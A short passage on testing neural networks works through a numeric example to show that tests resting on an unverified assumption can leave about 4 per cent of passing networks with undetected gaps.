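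If a limit is only an assumption, a network that passes a complete test set may still have a gap, as after any other search that finds no counterexample. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 networks satisfy the assumption and that half of these have a gap. The tests expose all 450 of those. The other 100 networks violate the assumption and all have gaps, but the tests expose only 80 of them. Of the 470 networks that survive, 20 have a gap, or about 4 per cent. All 20 violate the assumption, and repeating the same tests won't expose them. To lower the 4 per cent, researchers need different tests or better evidence that the assumption holds for the network they are testing.
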